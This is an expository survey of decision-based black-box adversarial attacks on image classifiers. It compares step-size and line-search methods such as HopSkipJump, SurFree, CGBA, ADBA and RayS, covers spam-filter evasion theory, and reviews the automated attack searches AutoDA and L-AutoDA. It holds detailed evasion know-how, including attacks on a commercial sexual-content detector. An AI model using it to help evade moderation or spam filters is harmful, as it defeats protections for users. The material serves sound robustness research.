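Suppose the boundary is flat, its closest point is 5 from the source image, and it is 10 away along the current search direction θ. Suppose also that θ and u have length 1 and that u is exactly the best direction to turn. Step sizes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 give boundary distances of 7.6, 6.4, 5.4 and 5.0. At 3.2 the distance rises to 5.1, so the attacker keeps 1.6. The five measurements take 10 queries each, or 50 in total.

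With a realistic estimate, the best step is much shorter. On a flat boundary it is

α = c × tan ψ,

where c is the cosine between u and the best turning direction, and ψ is the angle between θ and the direction of the closest boundary point. In the example ψ is 60 degrees, so a perfect estimate has a best step of 1.73. An estimate from 200 signs on a 224 × 224 colour image has a cosine of about 0.03, which reduces the best step to 0.05 and the gain to almost nothing: the boundary distance falls from 10 to 9.987. The attacker needs a tolerance well below 0.013 even to notice.

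The same poor estimate is far more useful early in an attack. If the current boundary distance is 50 times the smallest possible one, the best step is 1.5, which reduces the distance to about 28 times the smallest. These attacks search for the step instead of fixing it in advance because the best step differs by a factor of 30 between the two situations, and the attacker knows neither c nor ψ.

HopSkipJump instead starts with a long step from the boundary point x_b and halves it until it succeeds, because longer steps are better as long as they succeed. If the boundary in the example stayed flat, steps of 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 straight into the misclassified region would give distances of 8.5, 7.6, 6.6 and 5.8 after the next projection.

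As Debenedetti and colleagues point out, the halving also measures a distance, but from x_b instead of from the source image. If steps of 10 and 5 fail and 2.5 succeeds, the path from x_b leaves the misclassified region somewhere between 2.5 and 5, so the attacker knows the distance to the far side of that region to within a factor of two. A binary search between 2.5 and 5 could refine it to 0.001 with 12 more queries, but the attacker would gain little from this, because they only need a misclassified image from which to search back towards the source.

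OPT's rule tests the distance from the source image, which is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, but it requires measuring that distance at every trial. HopSkipJump's rule takes one query per trial but only tests whether the step stays inside the misclassified region.

### Searching along an arc

SurFree uses a single search to find the boundary and set the step. In the plane of the current direction and a new one, the attacker has to choose how far to turn and how much closer to move to the source image. Maho and colleagues show that on a flat boundary, each reduction in distance has one angle that is most likely to succeed, the angle whose cosine equals the fraction of the distance that remains. The attacker then has only one number to choose, and the possible points form the circle whose diameter runs from the source image to the boundary point.

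The circle works because any point on it forms a right angle with the two ends of its diameter, the source image and x_b. A flat boundary through x_b crosses the circle at one other point, where the line from the source image meets the boundary at a right angle, so that point is the closest boundary point in the plane. The arc runs through the misclassified region between x_b and that point, and through the correctly classified region beyond it. The label therefore changes only once, and a binary search over the angle finds the crossing.

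In the example above, with ψ = 60°, the label changes at 60°, where the distance is 10 × cos 60° = 5. OPT's doubling rule took five measurements to approach the same point.

SurFree turns towards random directions, so the best angle is often small and may lie on either side. If all the trial angles fail for one direction, the attacker shrinks the angles by 2 per cent for the next direction, and enlarges them again after a success. Maho and colleagues tested an option for curved boundaries, which measures a third boundary point at half the angle and fits a parabola through the three points. On MNIST, the two extra binary searches this option requires slowed the attack.

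*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) keeps the arc but chooses the plane more carefully. The attacker estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary from 30 labels in the first iteration, and from more in later ones, then searches the arc on that side. The attacker tries 45 degrees, then 67.5, 78.75 and so on until the model returns the correct label, then runs a binary search between that point and x_b with a tolerance of 0.0001. At a distance of 10, if the 45-degree trial already returns the correct label, the binary search takes 17 queries, so line search accounts for 18 of the 48 queries in the first iteration.

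Some earlier attacks also estimated the perpendicular direction but searched along a straight line in that direction from the source image. If the estimate is off, that line misses the closest point, and if the misclassified region is narrow, it may miss the region entirely. The arc always has one misclassified end and one correctly classified end, and no point on it is farther from the source image than x_b. In the worst case, the search returns to x_b and the distance stays the same. Errors in the estimate still affect the search if they tilt the plane, but not if they only rotate the estimate within it.

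The table gives median l2 distances that Reza and colleagues measured in untargeted attacks. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer classify ImageNet photographs, and the wide residual network classifies CIFAR-10.

| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 1.58 |
| ResNet-50 | CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer | SurFree | 14.96 | 4.11 | 2.53 |
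| Vision transformer | CGBA | 10.62 | 1.83 | 1.10 |
| Wide residual network | SurFree | 0.493 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Wide residual network | CGBA | 0.498 | 0.167 | 0.131 |

Reza and colleagues say that these results refute SurFree's premise that estimating a direction isn't worth the queries. They are right for most of the table, but CGBA's large lead on ImageNet at 1,000 queries seems to depend on searching in fewer dimensions. On CIFAR-10, where both attacks used the full image space, they were nearly level at 1,000 queries, with SurFree marginally ahead on the wide residual network and CGBA slightly ahead on a second network (0.409 against 0.428). In another test on 100 ImageNet images, with only a slight reduction in dimensions, SurFree reached 8.9 after 1,000 queries and CGBA 10.5, although CGBA led from 2,500 queries on.

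CGBA does badly in short targeted attacks, where the region of the target class is narrow and its boundary strongly curved. On ResNet-50, its median distance after 5,000 targeted queries was 41.7, compared with 34.6 for HopSkipJump. The variant CGBA-H reached 21.8. It starts at half the angle of the estimated direction and keeps halving the angle until the model returns the target class, much as HopSkipJump halves its step. It then runs a straight binary search back towards the source image. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) keeps CGBA's arc search and adds an estimate of how strongly the boundary curves.

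### Comparing directions without measuring them

Often the attacker only needs to find the best of several directions, so measuring the exact distance in each would waste queries. Reza and colleagues avoid this when picking a starting point for targeted attacks. They measure the boundary distance towards one image of the target class, then make a single check at that distance towards each of 49 others, and run a binary search only when the check succeeds. Trying 50 directions instead of one took about 110 extra queries and reduced the starting distance by more than 30, from about 85. Running a binary search in all 50 directions, at about 20 queries each, would have taken about 1,000 queries.

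Debenedetti and colleagues save queries in RayS by stopping a search once they know the new distance is less than 90 per cent of the old one. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids measuring the distance at all. Like RayS, it flips the signs in blocks of the image, but it tests two candidate directions at once, both at the same distance.

Suppose the best distance so far is 0.4, and the boundary distances along two candidate directions are 0.33 and 0.25. The attacker doesn't know these distances and checks both directions at 0.4. Both points are misclassified, so both candidates are improvements. At 0.2 both get the correct label. At 0.3 only the second is misclassified, so the attacker keeps the second candidate and records 0.3 as the new best distance. This comparison takes six queries, while two binary searches with a tolerance of 0.001 would take 18, but the recorded distance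 is 0.05 too large. If both points at 0.4 had received the correct label, the attacker would have dropped both candidates after two queries.

Wang and colleagues calculate that separating two directions takes four queries on average. If the shared distance is the median of the likely boundary distances, each direction has an even chance of succeeding there. Assuming the two boundary distances are independent, the chance that exactly one direction succeeds is 1/2, so the attacker needs two trials on average, with two queries each.

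The median lies above the midpoint because most candidates that improve on the best distance do so only slightly. In the distribution that Wang and colleagues fitted to their data, the median is about 73 per cent of the current best distance. Using medians instead of midpoints cut the queries per iteration from 4.3–4.8 to 3.4–3.9. It also made each improvement smaller, so the attack needed up to 18 per cent more iterations, but total queries still fell by 6 to 20 per cent. The measured averages are close to four, but they don't test the calculation directly because they include iterations that ended after two queries when neither candidate was an improvement.

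On six ImageNet networks with an l∞ limit of 0.05, the median version needed 35 to 58 per cent fewer queries than RayS. On ResNet-50, the average fell from 1,244 queries to 686, and both attacks succeeded on about 99 per cent of images. The saving is smaller than replacing a 10-query search with a 4-query comparison might suggest, because RayS runs its binary search only after a successful check, and both attacks use one query to reject a direction.

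### Images in whole colour steps

The smallest change to a colour value that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. RayS's default tolerance is 0.001, about a quarter of that. The last two or so queries of a search at that tolerance give the attacker no information, because rounding removes the differences between the images. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues note that many attacks need substantial changes before they work on a real service.

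A coarser tolerance avoids the wasted queries but hides small improvements. RayS keeps a new direction only if it shortens the l∞ distance. If that distance is measured in whole colour steps, the smallest possible improvement from 8/255 is to 7/255, a reduction of 12.5 per cent. If flipping a block would shorten the true distance by 3 per cent, the attacker usually sees no difference and undoes the flip, even though a series of such flips might have added up to a full step.

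Debenedetti and colleagues set the tolerance to 1/255 when they attacked a commercial detector of sexual content. RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median distance of 32/255, a visible change. It had reached 8/255 with 328 queries on an ImageNet network with unrounded inputs. The researchers suspect that rounding made the detector harder to evade, but the two models differ in other ways too.

Rounding also casts doubt on the smallest published l2 distances. After 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, CGBA's median distance was 0.59. If that change were spread evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers, each would change by 0.0015, which is less than half a colour step, and saving the image as an ordinary file would restore the source exactly. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the change would survive, but the rounded image might no longer be adversarial.

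### Earlier theory: spam filters and many lines

Line search against classifiers is older than attacks on deep networks. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who can test whether a filter would block a given message. The filter is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature of the message by a weight, adds the results, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The filter blocks the spammer's ideal message. Each change to a feature makes the message worse for the spammer by a known amount, and the spammer wants to get past the filter with the least total harm to the message.

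The spammer first turns a blocked message into an accepted one by changing one feature at a time. The feature that flips the label must have a non-zero weight, and a binary search along it finds a message close to the boundary. The spammer then moves 1 unit away along the same feature and searches along each of the other features. Each search takes exponentially longer steps until the label changes, then uses binary search to locate the boundary more precisely. The distance to the boundary along a feature is inversely proportional to that feature's weight. If one feature has to change by 0.5 and another by 2, the first has four times the weight.

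With a linear filter and costs that add up across features, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Lowd and Meek prove that the spammer can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost. The number of queries needed to search along each feature grows only logarithmically with the accuracy and with the ratio between the weights, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of features. The method needs continuous features. When each feature is either present or absent, there is no line to search along, and even finding out whether a feature matters can be computationally intractable. For such features, Lowd and Meek still guarantee at most twice the minimum cost if all changes cost the same.

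Nelson and colleagues showed that the attacker can evade a filter without learning its weights. Their method works when the set of blocked inputs is convex, as it is for linear filters, and distance from the original input is measured by a weighted l1 norm, the weighted sum of the absolute changes to the features. For an input with D features, the attacker picks a distance C and queries the 2D points reached by raising or lowering a single feature until the distance is C. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity means that it blocks every input within distance C, so any evasion must be farther away. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evasion at distance C. Either result narrows the range of possible minimum distances, and the attacker continues with a binary search on C.

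If the binary search takes L steps, this multi-line search takes at most 2D × L queries. It often takes fewer, because once one line succeeds at cost C, the attacker can drop every line that failed at C. Those lines can't succeed at a lower cost.

How much this helps depends on the shape of the blocked set. Searching all lines in parallel works best when the set is elongated, because the attacker can drop many lines early, while searching them one after another works best when it is round. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) gives both methods the same bounds, on the order of D + L queries at best and D × L at worst, but the best shape for one method is the worst for the other. To depend less on the shape, the attacker can search one line for about √L steps, check the others at the resulting lower limit, and repeat. The paper proves that this takes on the order of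 L + √L × D queries, and that every method needs at least the larger of D and L in the worst case.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. With that many features and L = 10, the simple method needs at most 61,440 queries, and the mixed method needs about 19,000, up to a constant factor. No method can guarantee fewer than 3,072. ADBA's shared distance applies the same idea to two lines instead of thousands, but without the guarantee.

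The guarantee doesn't apply to the usual attacks on images, because a neural network's classes may not be convex and these attacks normally measure perturbations with the l2 or l∞ norm. For norms other than l1, Nelson and colleagues show that the number of lines needed to rule out a smaller perturbation that also evades the classifier can grow exponentially with D.

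## Which parts of an attack are scalar operations and which are vector operations?

A line search finds a single number, a scalar, while a search direction for a CIFAR-10 image is a vector with 3,072 entries. Attacks mix the two at nearly every step, but writing an attack as a list of single calculations separates them. *AutoDA* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) does this with a small programming language, designed so that a computer could search for new decision-based attacks. The language was first described in a 2021 preprint, *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*.

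### A language of ten operations

Every value in the language is either a scalar (a single number) or a vector with as many entries as the image. Programs can use only ten operations.

| Group | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on scalars | add, subtract, multiply or divide two scalars | scalar |
| Arithmetic that returns a vector | add or subtract two vectors, multiply or divide a vector by a scalar | vector |
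| Vectors to scalars | dot product of two vectors, norm of one vector | scalar |

Only the dot product and the norm produce a number from an image, and a number can affect an image only by multiplying or dividing it.

The language is typed, so each operation accepts only certain kinds of value. DIV.VS, for example, divides a vector by a scalar. No operation adds a scalar to a vector, so a program containing that addition is invalid. Programs have no loops, so each line runs once, from top to bottom, and creates a new variable.

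A program takes three vectors (the source image x₀, the current adversarial image x and Gaussian noise n) and a scalar step parameter s, and outputs one new image. The rest of the attack is a fixed loop outside the program, the random walk from the Boundary Attack. The attacker runs the program and keeps the new image if it is closer to the source image and the model misclassifies it. All queries happen in this loop.

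These rules restrict the programs more than the list of operations suggests. The vector operations only add, subtract and scale, so every vector in a program has the form

αx₀ + βx + γn,

where α, β and γ are scalars. However long the program is, it settles only three numbers, and the noise supplies the only new direction.

### The Boundary Attack as a program

Fu and colleagues checked that the language can express the Boundary Attack's proposal step, and their version has 20 operations. The program below also has 20 operations and follows Brendel and colleagues' description of the attack. It needs two parameters, δ for the relative length of the sideways step and ε for the inward step. Variable names start with v for vectors and s for scalars.

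| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v1 = x₀ − x | from the current image to the source image |
| s2 = ‖v1‖ | current distance |
| v3 = v1 / s2 | direction towards the source image |
| s4 = n · v3 | how much of the noise lies along that direction |
| v5 = s4 × v3 | that part of the noise as a vector |
| v6 = n − v5 | the sideways part of the noise |
| s7 = ‖v6‖ | its length |
| s8 = δ × s2 | desired length of the sideways step |
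| s9 = s8 / s7 | scaling factor |
| v10 = s9 × v6 | sideways step |
| v11 = x + v10 | image after the sideways step |
| v12 = x₀ − v11 | from there to the source image |
| s13 = ‖v12‖ | new distance, slightly too large |
| v14 = v12 / s13 | new direction towards the source image |
| s15 = s13 − s2 | excess distance |
| v16 = s15 × v14 | correction |
| v17 = v11 + v16 | image back at the old distance |
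| s18 = ε × s2 | length of the inward step |
| v19 = s18 × v14 | inward step |
| v20 = v17 + v19 | proposed image |

Twelve lines return vectors and eight return scalars. Only three lines set a direction. Lines v3 and v14 point towards the source image, and v6 points sideways. Lines s8, s15 and s18 give the lengths of the three moves. The program then multiplies each direction by its length and adds the result to the image.

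In the original attack, the attacker queries v17 before adding the inward step, which a program in this language can't do.

The inward step is necessary because random noise almost never brings an image closer to the source. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, prove a limit on how often it does. If each entry of the noise has standard deviation σ, the chance is at most

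4r² / (σ²d²),

where r is the current distance. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise whose total length is 10 per cent of r, this limit is 13 per cent. The actual chance is only about 0.3 per cent, and for a 224 × 224 colour image it is practically zero. Their Evolutionary Attack therefore adds μ(x₀ − x) to the noise, where the scalar μ sets the strength of the pull towards the source image.

### A program with ten operations

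The best program from Fu and colleagues' automated search, AutoDA 1st, has half as many operations as the Boundary Attack's proposal step. Its calculation is equivalent to these ten lines:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v1 = x₀ − x | from the current image to the source image |
| s2 = ‖v1‖ | current distance, r |
| v3 = v1 / s2 | direction towards the source image, u |
| v4 = s × n | scaled noise |
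| v5 = v3 + v4 | direction plus noise |
| s6 = v4 · v5 | s²‖n‖² + s(u · n) |
| v7 = s6 × v3 | step along u |
| v8 = v7 − v4 | the same step with the noise subtracted |
| v9 = s2 × v8 | the move, scaled to the current distance |
| v10 = x + v9 | proposed image |

It is hard to see from the lines why this works. The explanation that follows is algebra on the program, not a result from the paper. Write a for s²‖n‖² and b for s(u · n), so that s6 is a + b. The proposed image is then

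x + r[(a + b)u − sn].

The scaled noise sn consists of a part along u, which is bu, and a sideways part, which can be written as se. Subtracting sn therefore cancels the b, and the proposed image is

x + r(au − se).

This is a random sideways step plus an inward step of relative length a. The remaining distance along u is r(1 − a). The squared length of the sideways step is r²(a − b²), because the squared length of sn is a and the part along u accounts for b² of it. By Pythagoras, the new squared distance from the source image is

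r²[(1 − a)² + a − b²] = r²(1 − a + a² − b²).

In high dimensions b² is tiny compared with a, so the new image is closer whenever a is less than 1. The sideways step alone would increase the distance, so the inward step has to more than offset it. If a is 0.01, the sideways step is 10 per cent of the distance and the inward step is 1 per cent, as in the earlier Boundary Attack example. About half of the inward step offsets the sideways step, and the image ends up 0.5 per cent closer.

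In AutoDA 1st, the inward length is always the square of the sideways length when both are measured in units of the current distance. One parameter therefore replaces the Boundary Attack's two, and the program needs no correction back to the old distance.

### Why the step parameter depends on image size

The formula also explains why *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* uses a smaller s on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, s is 0.01. On ImageNet images of 299 × 299 pixels, this value failed a test that requires proposals to be closer to the source image, so the researchers lowered it to 0.001.

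The square of each noise entry averages 1, so ‖n‖² is close to d and a is close to s²d. On CIFAR-10, s = 0.01 gives a ≈ 0.31, and the new distance is √(1 − 0.31 + 0.09), or about 0.89 times the old one. A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 numbers, so the same s gives a ≈ 27. The proposed image is then about 26 times as far from the source image as the current one. With s = 0.001 on an image of this size, a is 0.27 and the distance falls by 10 per cent.

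More generally, a proposal can be closer only if s is less than 1/√d. This limit is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0019 for the larger images. The best possible reduction is 13 per cent, when a is 0.5. Neither the limit nor the best reduction depends on the current distance, because line v9 scales the whole move by r.

The second-best program, AutoDA 2nd, has 13 operations. It differs from the first only in multiplying the step along u by 1 + 1/‖x‖. The three extra operations compute the norm of x, divide by it and add the result. If a typical entry of a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.5, the norm is about 28, so the factor lengthens the step by less than 4 per cent. For a 299 × 299 image the change is about 0.4 per cent.

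The factor has no obvious geometric purpose, because the norm of x measures the image's brightness, not its distance from the source image or the boundary. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the factor would practically disappear. It is probably unnecessary but harmless, which would explain why the search did not remove it.

### Adjusting one number from the success rate

The outer loop changes s after every proposal. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *L-AutoDA*, who later used a language model to write programs for the same loop, adopted this rule and set out its formulas. Let k be 1 if the latest proposal was misclassified and closer, and 0 otherwise. The attacker keeps a running success rate p and updates both numbers:

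p ← 0.95p + 0.05k

s ← s × f(p)^0.1.

The function f(p) is 0.5 + 2p for success rates p up to 0.25 and 5/6 + 2p/3 above that. It equals 0.5 when no proposals succeed, 1 when a quarter succeed and 1.5 when all do. The step parameter therefore shrinks when p is below 0.25 and grows when p is above it.

The rule reacts gradually. If p starts at 0.25 and ten proposals in a row fail, p falls to 0.15 and s falls by 12 per cent. If the attacker had started with s = 0.01 on the 299 × 299 images, the rule would have lowered s far enough, but this would have taken about 44 failures.

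Success-rate rules like this are much older than adversarial attacks. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) credits Rechenberg with the original, the one-fifth success rule. It applies to searches that propose one random change at a time and keep it if the result is no worse. Very short steps succeed about half the time but make little progress, while very long steps nearly always fail. According to *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013), the best success rate is about 0.27 when the function is the squared distance to a point and the dimension is very large. One-fifth is a compromise between this rate and the different best rate for a second test function. AutoDA's target of 0.25 is close to both 0.27 and one-fifth, although neither test function includes a decision boundary.

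A short calculation shows which value of s the rule would settle on in an idealised attack. Suppose the current image lies exactly on a flat boundary, and let ψ be the angle at the source image between the current image and the closest boundary point. The inward step moves the image towards the correctly classified side by ra cos ψ. The sideways step moves it towards one side or the other by rs sin ψ times a random number from a standard normal distribution. The model misclassifies the new image if the sideways step outweighs the inward one, which happens a quarter of the time when

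s = 0.67 × tan ψ / d.

The table applies this formula to two stages of an attack. In the early stage, the current image is 50 times as far from the source image as the closest boundary point. In the late stage it is twice as far, so ψ is 60 degrees.

| Image | Stage | s | a | Reduction in distance per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | early | 0.011 | 0.37 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | late | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.02% |
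| 299 × 299 | early | 0.00013 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| 299 × 299 | late | 0.000004 | 0.000005 | 0.0003% |

The starting value of 0.01 is almost exactly right for the early stage on CIFAR-10. By the late stage the best s is about 29 times smaller, and the attacker can find it without knowing ψ or the shape of the boundary. But even with the best step size, random directions keep progress per query proportional to 1/d at each stage, so the larger image takes 87 times as many queries for the same relative improvement once the steps are small. Real attacks should do somewhat better than the table's figures, because an accepted image usually lies slightly inside the misclassified region, which gives the next proposal more room.

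The program that *L-AutoDA* reports as its best relies on the feedback rule even more. It proposes

x + s(1 + 1/N)(x₀ − x) + s(1 + s/N)n,

where N is the larger of the current distance and the norm of the noise. The factor 1 + 1/N resembles the one in AutoDA 2nd and matters just as little. The important difference is that the noise term isn't multiplied by the current distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, the sideways step is about 55s whether the image is 10 or 0.5 from the source.

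The proposal is closer on average only if s is less than about 2r²/d. This limit is 0.065 at a distance of 10 but 0.00016 at a distance of 0.5, so s has to fall by a factor of 400 as the attack proceeds. In AutoDA 1st the corresponding limit stays at 0.018, because one multiplication by a scalar makes this adjustment without feedback.

### One number against thousands

None of the lines in these programs queries the model, so the distinction between scalars and vectors hardly affects computing time. It does affect the number of queries, because each label the model returns gives at most one yes-or-no answer about a quantity the attacker doesn't know. A binary search with tolerance η takes about log₂(1/η) queries, whatever the size of the image. If the unknown is a direction, one answer constrains only one of its d dimensions.

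*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) makes this division precise for optimization in which each query reveals only which of two points has the lower value. Its method picks one coordinate at random, runs a line search along it and repeats. The number of comparisons that guarantees a chosen accuracy is the number of line searches, which grows in proportion to d, multiplied by the number of comparisons in each search, which grows with the logarithm of 1/η.

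For the easiest kind of function, one that curves equally in every direction, the bound from Jamieson and colleagues allows about 8,500 line searches to halve the remaining error in 3,072 dimensions. Doubling the dimension doubles this number, while halving the tolerance adds only four comparisons to each line search. They also prove that every comparison-based method needs a number of queries at least proportional to the dimension, however it chooses its points.

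These results require the function to be strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped everywhere), and the boundary distance g(θ) is not. Comparisons also take fewer queries in the theory than in an attack, where comparing two unmeasured directions takes several. The proportions are still a useful guide to where an attacker can save queries. A better source of directions can save hundreds, while a more efficient line search saves at most the few it uses.

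An estimated direction is a sum of random vectors with scalar weights. Drawing the vectors takes no queries, so the estimate uses queries only to measure the weights. HopSkipJump uses many rough weights of 1 or −1, while OPT uses a few precisely measured ones.

ARS-OPT combines vector and scalar operations. It estimates a direction v from 200 signs, as in Sign-OPT, but these signs contain almost no information about how steeply the boundary distance changes along v. ARS-OPT estimates that slope from two distance measurements, one at the look-ahead direction and one a short way along v. If each measurement takes 10 queries, estimating the direction takes 200 queries and estimating the slope takes 20.

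Xu and colleagues then calculate the step by multiplying v by the slope and a fixed constant, and they cap its length. A steeper slope gives a longer step, up to the cap, without the distance measurements that Sign-OPT needs for its trial steps. The weight w for the look-ahead direction is another scalar that takes no queries, because it is the solution of a quadratic equation. However, the fixed constant has to suit the model, whereas a search for the step size adapts to it.

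Other attacks keep more than one vector between iterations. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026), the attacker draws groups of perturbations from a normal distribution and moves the distribution towards the best ones. A mean vector sets the distribution's centre, a second vector sets how much each entry varies, and a scalar σ sets the overall spread. The attack does not store how each pair of entries varies together, because the full covariance matrix for a 224 × 224 colour image would hold about 23 billion numbers. It stores only the 150,528 numbers on the diagonal.

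Their attack also shows that changing a single scalar, σ, can be enough to find misclassified samples. The mean perturbation starts at zero, so the first samples surround the source image, and the model usually classifies all of them correctly. The attacker then multiplies σ by a constant factor in each round until misclassified samples appear. This is a line search outwards in many random directions at once. The attacker starts to adjust the two vectors only after this search.

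### What the language leaves out

A program in Fu and colleagues' language can't contain a query. The outer loop gives it one noise vector and checks the resulting image only after the program finishes. The program therefore can't estimate a gradient. HopSkipJump's gradient estimate is a sum that uses only allowed operations, but its weights come from labels that the attacker has to collect during the calculation. A program can't do a line search either, because each point depends on the answer to the previous query.

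The program could still process a gradient estimate if the attacker supplied one as an additional input, but the part of the attack that uses most of the queries would then take place outside the language. *L-AutoDA* has the same restriction, even though its language model writes ordinary code. Its programs also return one image at a time to a fixed random-walk loop, and the paper leaves attacks that estimate gradients for later work.

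Two other limits follow from the form αx₀ + βx + γn. The ten operations can't treat one entry of a vector differently from another, so a program can't flip the signs in a block of the image as RayS does, smooth the noise across neighbouring pixels, or give each entry its own variance as Dong and colleagues do. A program also has no memory apart from the current image and s, so it can't avoid directions that have already failed, as SurFree does, or build up momentum, as ARS-OPT does. A search through this language can therefore find better ways to set the lengths in a random walk, but the walk's directions will always come from fresh noise and the line to the source image.

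## Can attack procedures be discovered automatically?

Fu and colleagues generated random programs in their ten-operation language and tested each one as the proposal step of an attack. Two of the programs performed about as well as the strongest decision-based attacks that people had designed by then.

The search could change only the proposal step, and the random-walk loop around it was fixed. Fu and colleagues chose this template because the Boundary Attack and the Evolutionary Attack use nearly the same loop and differ mainly in the short piece of code that computes the next image. They considered only untargeted attacks with the l2 norm.

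### Generating and filtering random programs

Most random programs are useless, so Fu and colleagues built two assumptions, or priors, into the program generator. The first is that good programs are compact. Random programs often contain lines whose results no later line uses, and the generator makes such lines rarer. The second is that a good program needs the current distance from the source image and the direction towards it, so the generator supplies both. Calculating them takes three operations. These are the first three operations in AutoDA 1st, the best program from the search, so the search had to find the other seven.

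Two filters then discard bad programs without querying a classifier. The inputs check rejects any program that doesn't use all three of the source image, the current image and the noise. The distance test runs the program and rejects it if the proposed image is no closer to the source image than the current one. Over 50 runs, the generator produced about 125 billion programs. The inputs check removed 45.475 per cent of them and the distance test 54.497 per cent, which left 0.028 per cent, or about 35 million.

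Only about one in 2,000 of the programs that reached the distance test passed it. One reason is that the noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55, the same as the distance between a completely black image and a completely white one. A program that adds the noise without shrinking it therefore almost always proposes an image that is farther away.

The filters make the search feasible. Each run could use up to 500 million queries, or about 700 for each program that passed both filters. If Fu and colleagues had used 700 queries on every program, a run would have covered only about 700,000 programs, of which about 200 would have been worth testing.

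The remaining programs attacked a small, fast network, an EfficientNet that handled only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It processed more than 60,000 images a second on one graphics card, so 500 million queries took at most about 2.3 hours. In the first stage, each program attacked a handful of images for 100 steps, and only the best program in each batch went on to the second stage, which had 10,000 steps. Fu and colleagues scored programs by their distortion ratio, the final distance from the source image divided by the starting distance.

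The lowest ratio in each of the 50 runs averaged 0.01797, with a standard deviation of 0.00043. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* gives the two best ratios as 0.01699 for AutoDA 1st and 0.01705 for AutoDA 2nd. An AutoDA 1st attack that starts at a distance of 10 would end at about 0.17.

The runs produced similar results. AutoDA 1st is 2.3 standard deviations better than the average run, which is about what you would expect by chance from the best of 50 similar results. The two best programs are also almost the same, since AutoDA 2nd only adds a factor that hardly changes the step. Random search generates each program from scratch instead of modifying earlier ones, so it found nearly the same formula twice independently. More runs would probably not have found anything much better.

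### The benchmark against human designs

Fu and colleagues tested both programs on four CIFAR-10 networks with up to 20,000 queries per image. Both were much stronger than the Boundary Attack. They also outperformed Sign-OPT for about the first 7,000 queries, but Sign-OPT ended with slightly smaller perturbations.

The early lead may come from how often each attack can move. Sign-OPT uses about 200 queries to estimate each direction, so 7,000 queries allow at most 35 steps, whereas a random-walk attacker can move after any query. The selection procedure may also have contributed, because the search dropped any program that made slow progress in its first 100 steps, even if it might have done well later.

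The comparison also covered two CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples and two ImageNet networks. All the test networks differed from the small network used in the search, so the programs did not depend on that network's peculiarities.

The 2021 preprint describes the programs' performance relative to the best existing attacks as "comparable or better", but in the 2022 conference version Fu and colleagues call it only "comparable". The later wording fits the Sign-OPT result better, because neither attack performs better throughout.

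### Are human designs near the best?

Fu and colleagues infer from the close results that the human-designed attacks are "near optimal in our search space". Taken literally, this doesn't follow. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump are outside the search space, because a program in this language can't query the model while it runs. The Boundary Attack's proposal step is in the space, but the attack itself was clearly weaker than the new programs.

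The new programs seem to be near the best in the space. One check is to compare them with SurFree's circle, whose points are the most likely to succeed for each reduction in distance on a flat boundary. On the circle, a sideways step of 10 per cent of the current distance goes with an inward step of 1.01 per cent, and AutoDA 1st moves inwards by 1 per cent.

The match is less exact for long steps, but this lowers the success rate only slightly. If the current CIFAR-10 image is 50 times as far from the source image as the closest boundary point is, and each success reduces the image's distance from the source by 12 per cent, AutoDA 1st succeeds on about 25 per cent of its proposals. The best angle for the same reduction would succeed on about 27 per cent. This calculation is not in the paper and assumes a flat boundary, but it suggests that no program could do much better.

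The Boundary Attack can propose almost the same images as AutoDA 1st, for example if the attacker moves sideways by 10 per cent, projects back to the old distance and then moves inwards by 0.5 per cent. So the human-designed formula was already close to the best. Most of the possible improvement was probably in how the attacker sets the step lengths, where AutoDA 1st has one parameter to adjust instead of two and needs no extra queries for the sideways step.

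Decision-based attacks could still improve after AutoDA kept up with the best attacks of 2020. On an ImageNet transformer, Xu and colleagues later cut Sign-OPT's average distance by more than half using momentum and coarse patterns, which AutoDA's language can't express. AutoDA's search also can't test whether a random walk is the right approach, because it only considers random walks.

The attacks a search can find depend on its building blocks. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues built a search space from reusable parts of existing attacks, instead of the basic arithmetic used in AutoDA. They wanted to automate the work of an expert who tailors an attack to each new defence. A random combination of proven parts is much more likely to work than a random list of additions and divisions. But such a search can only recombine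 existing ideas, while AutoDA can also produce new formulas.

### A language model as the designer

L-AutoDA (Guo et al., 2024) kept AutoDA's loop but replaced random generation with an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote the proposal step. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, far weaker than the models of 2026, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

GPT-3.5 first wrote candidate programs from a description of the inputs. The search then ran for 20 generations of ten candidates each. The researchers gave the model pairs of existing programs and asked it to combine each pair, and with 50 per cent probability they also asked for a small modification. They kept the programs that reached the smallest average perturbation.

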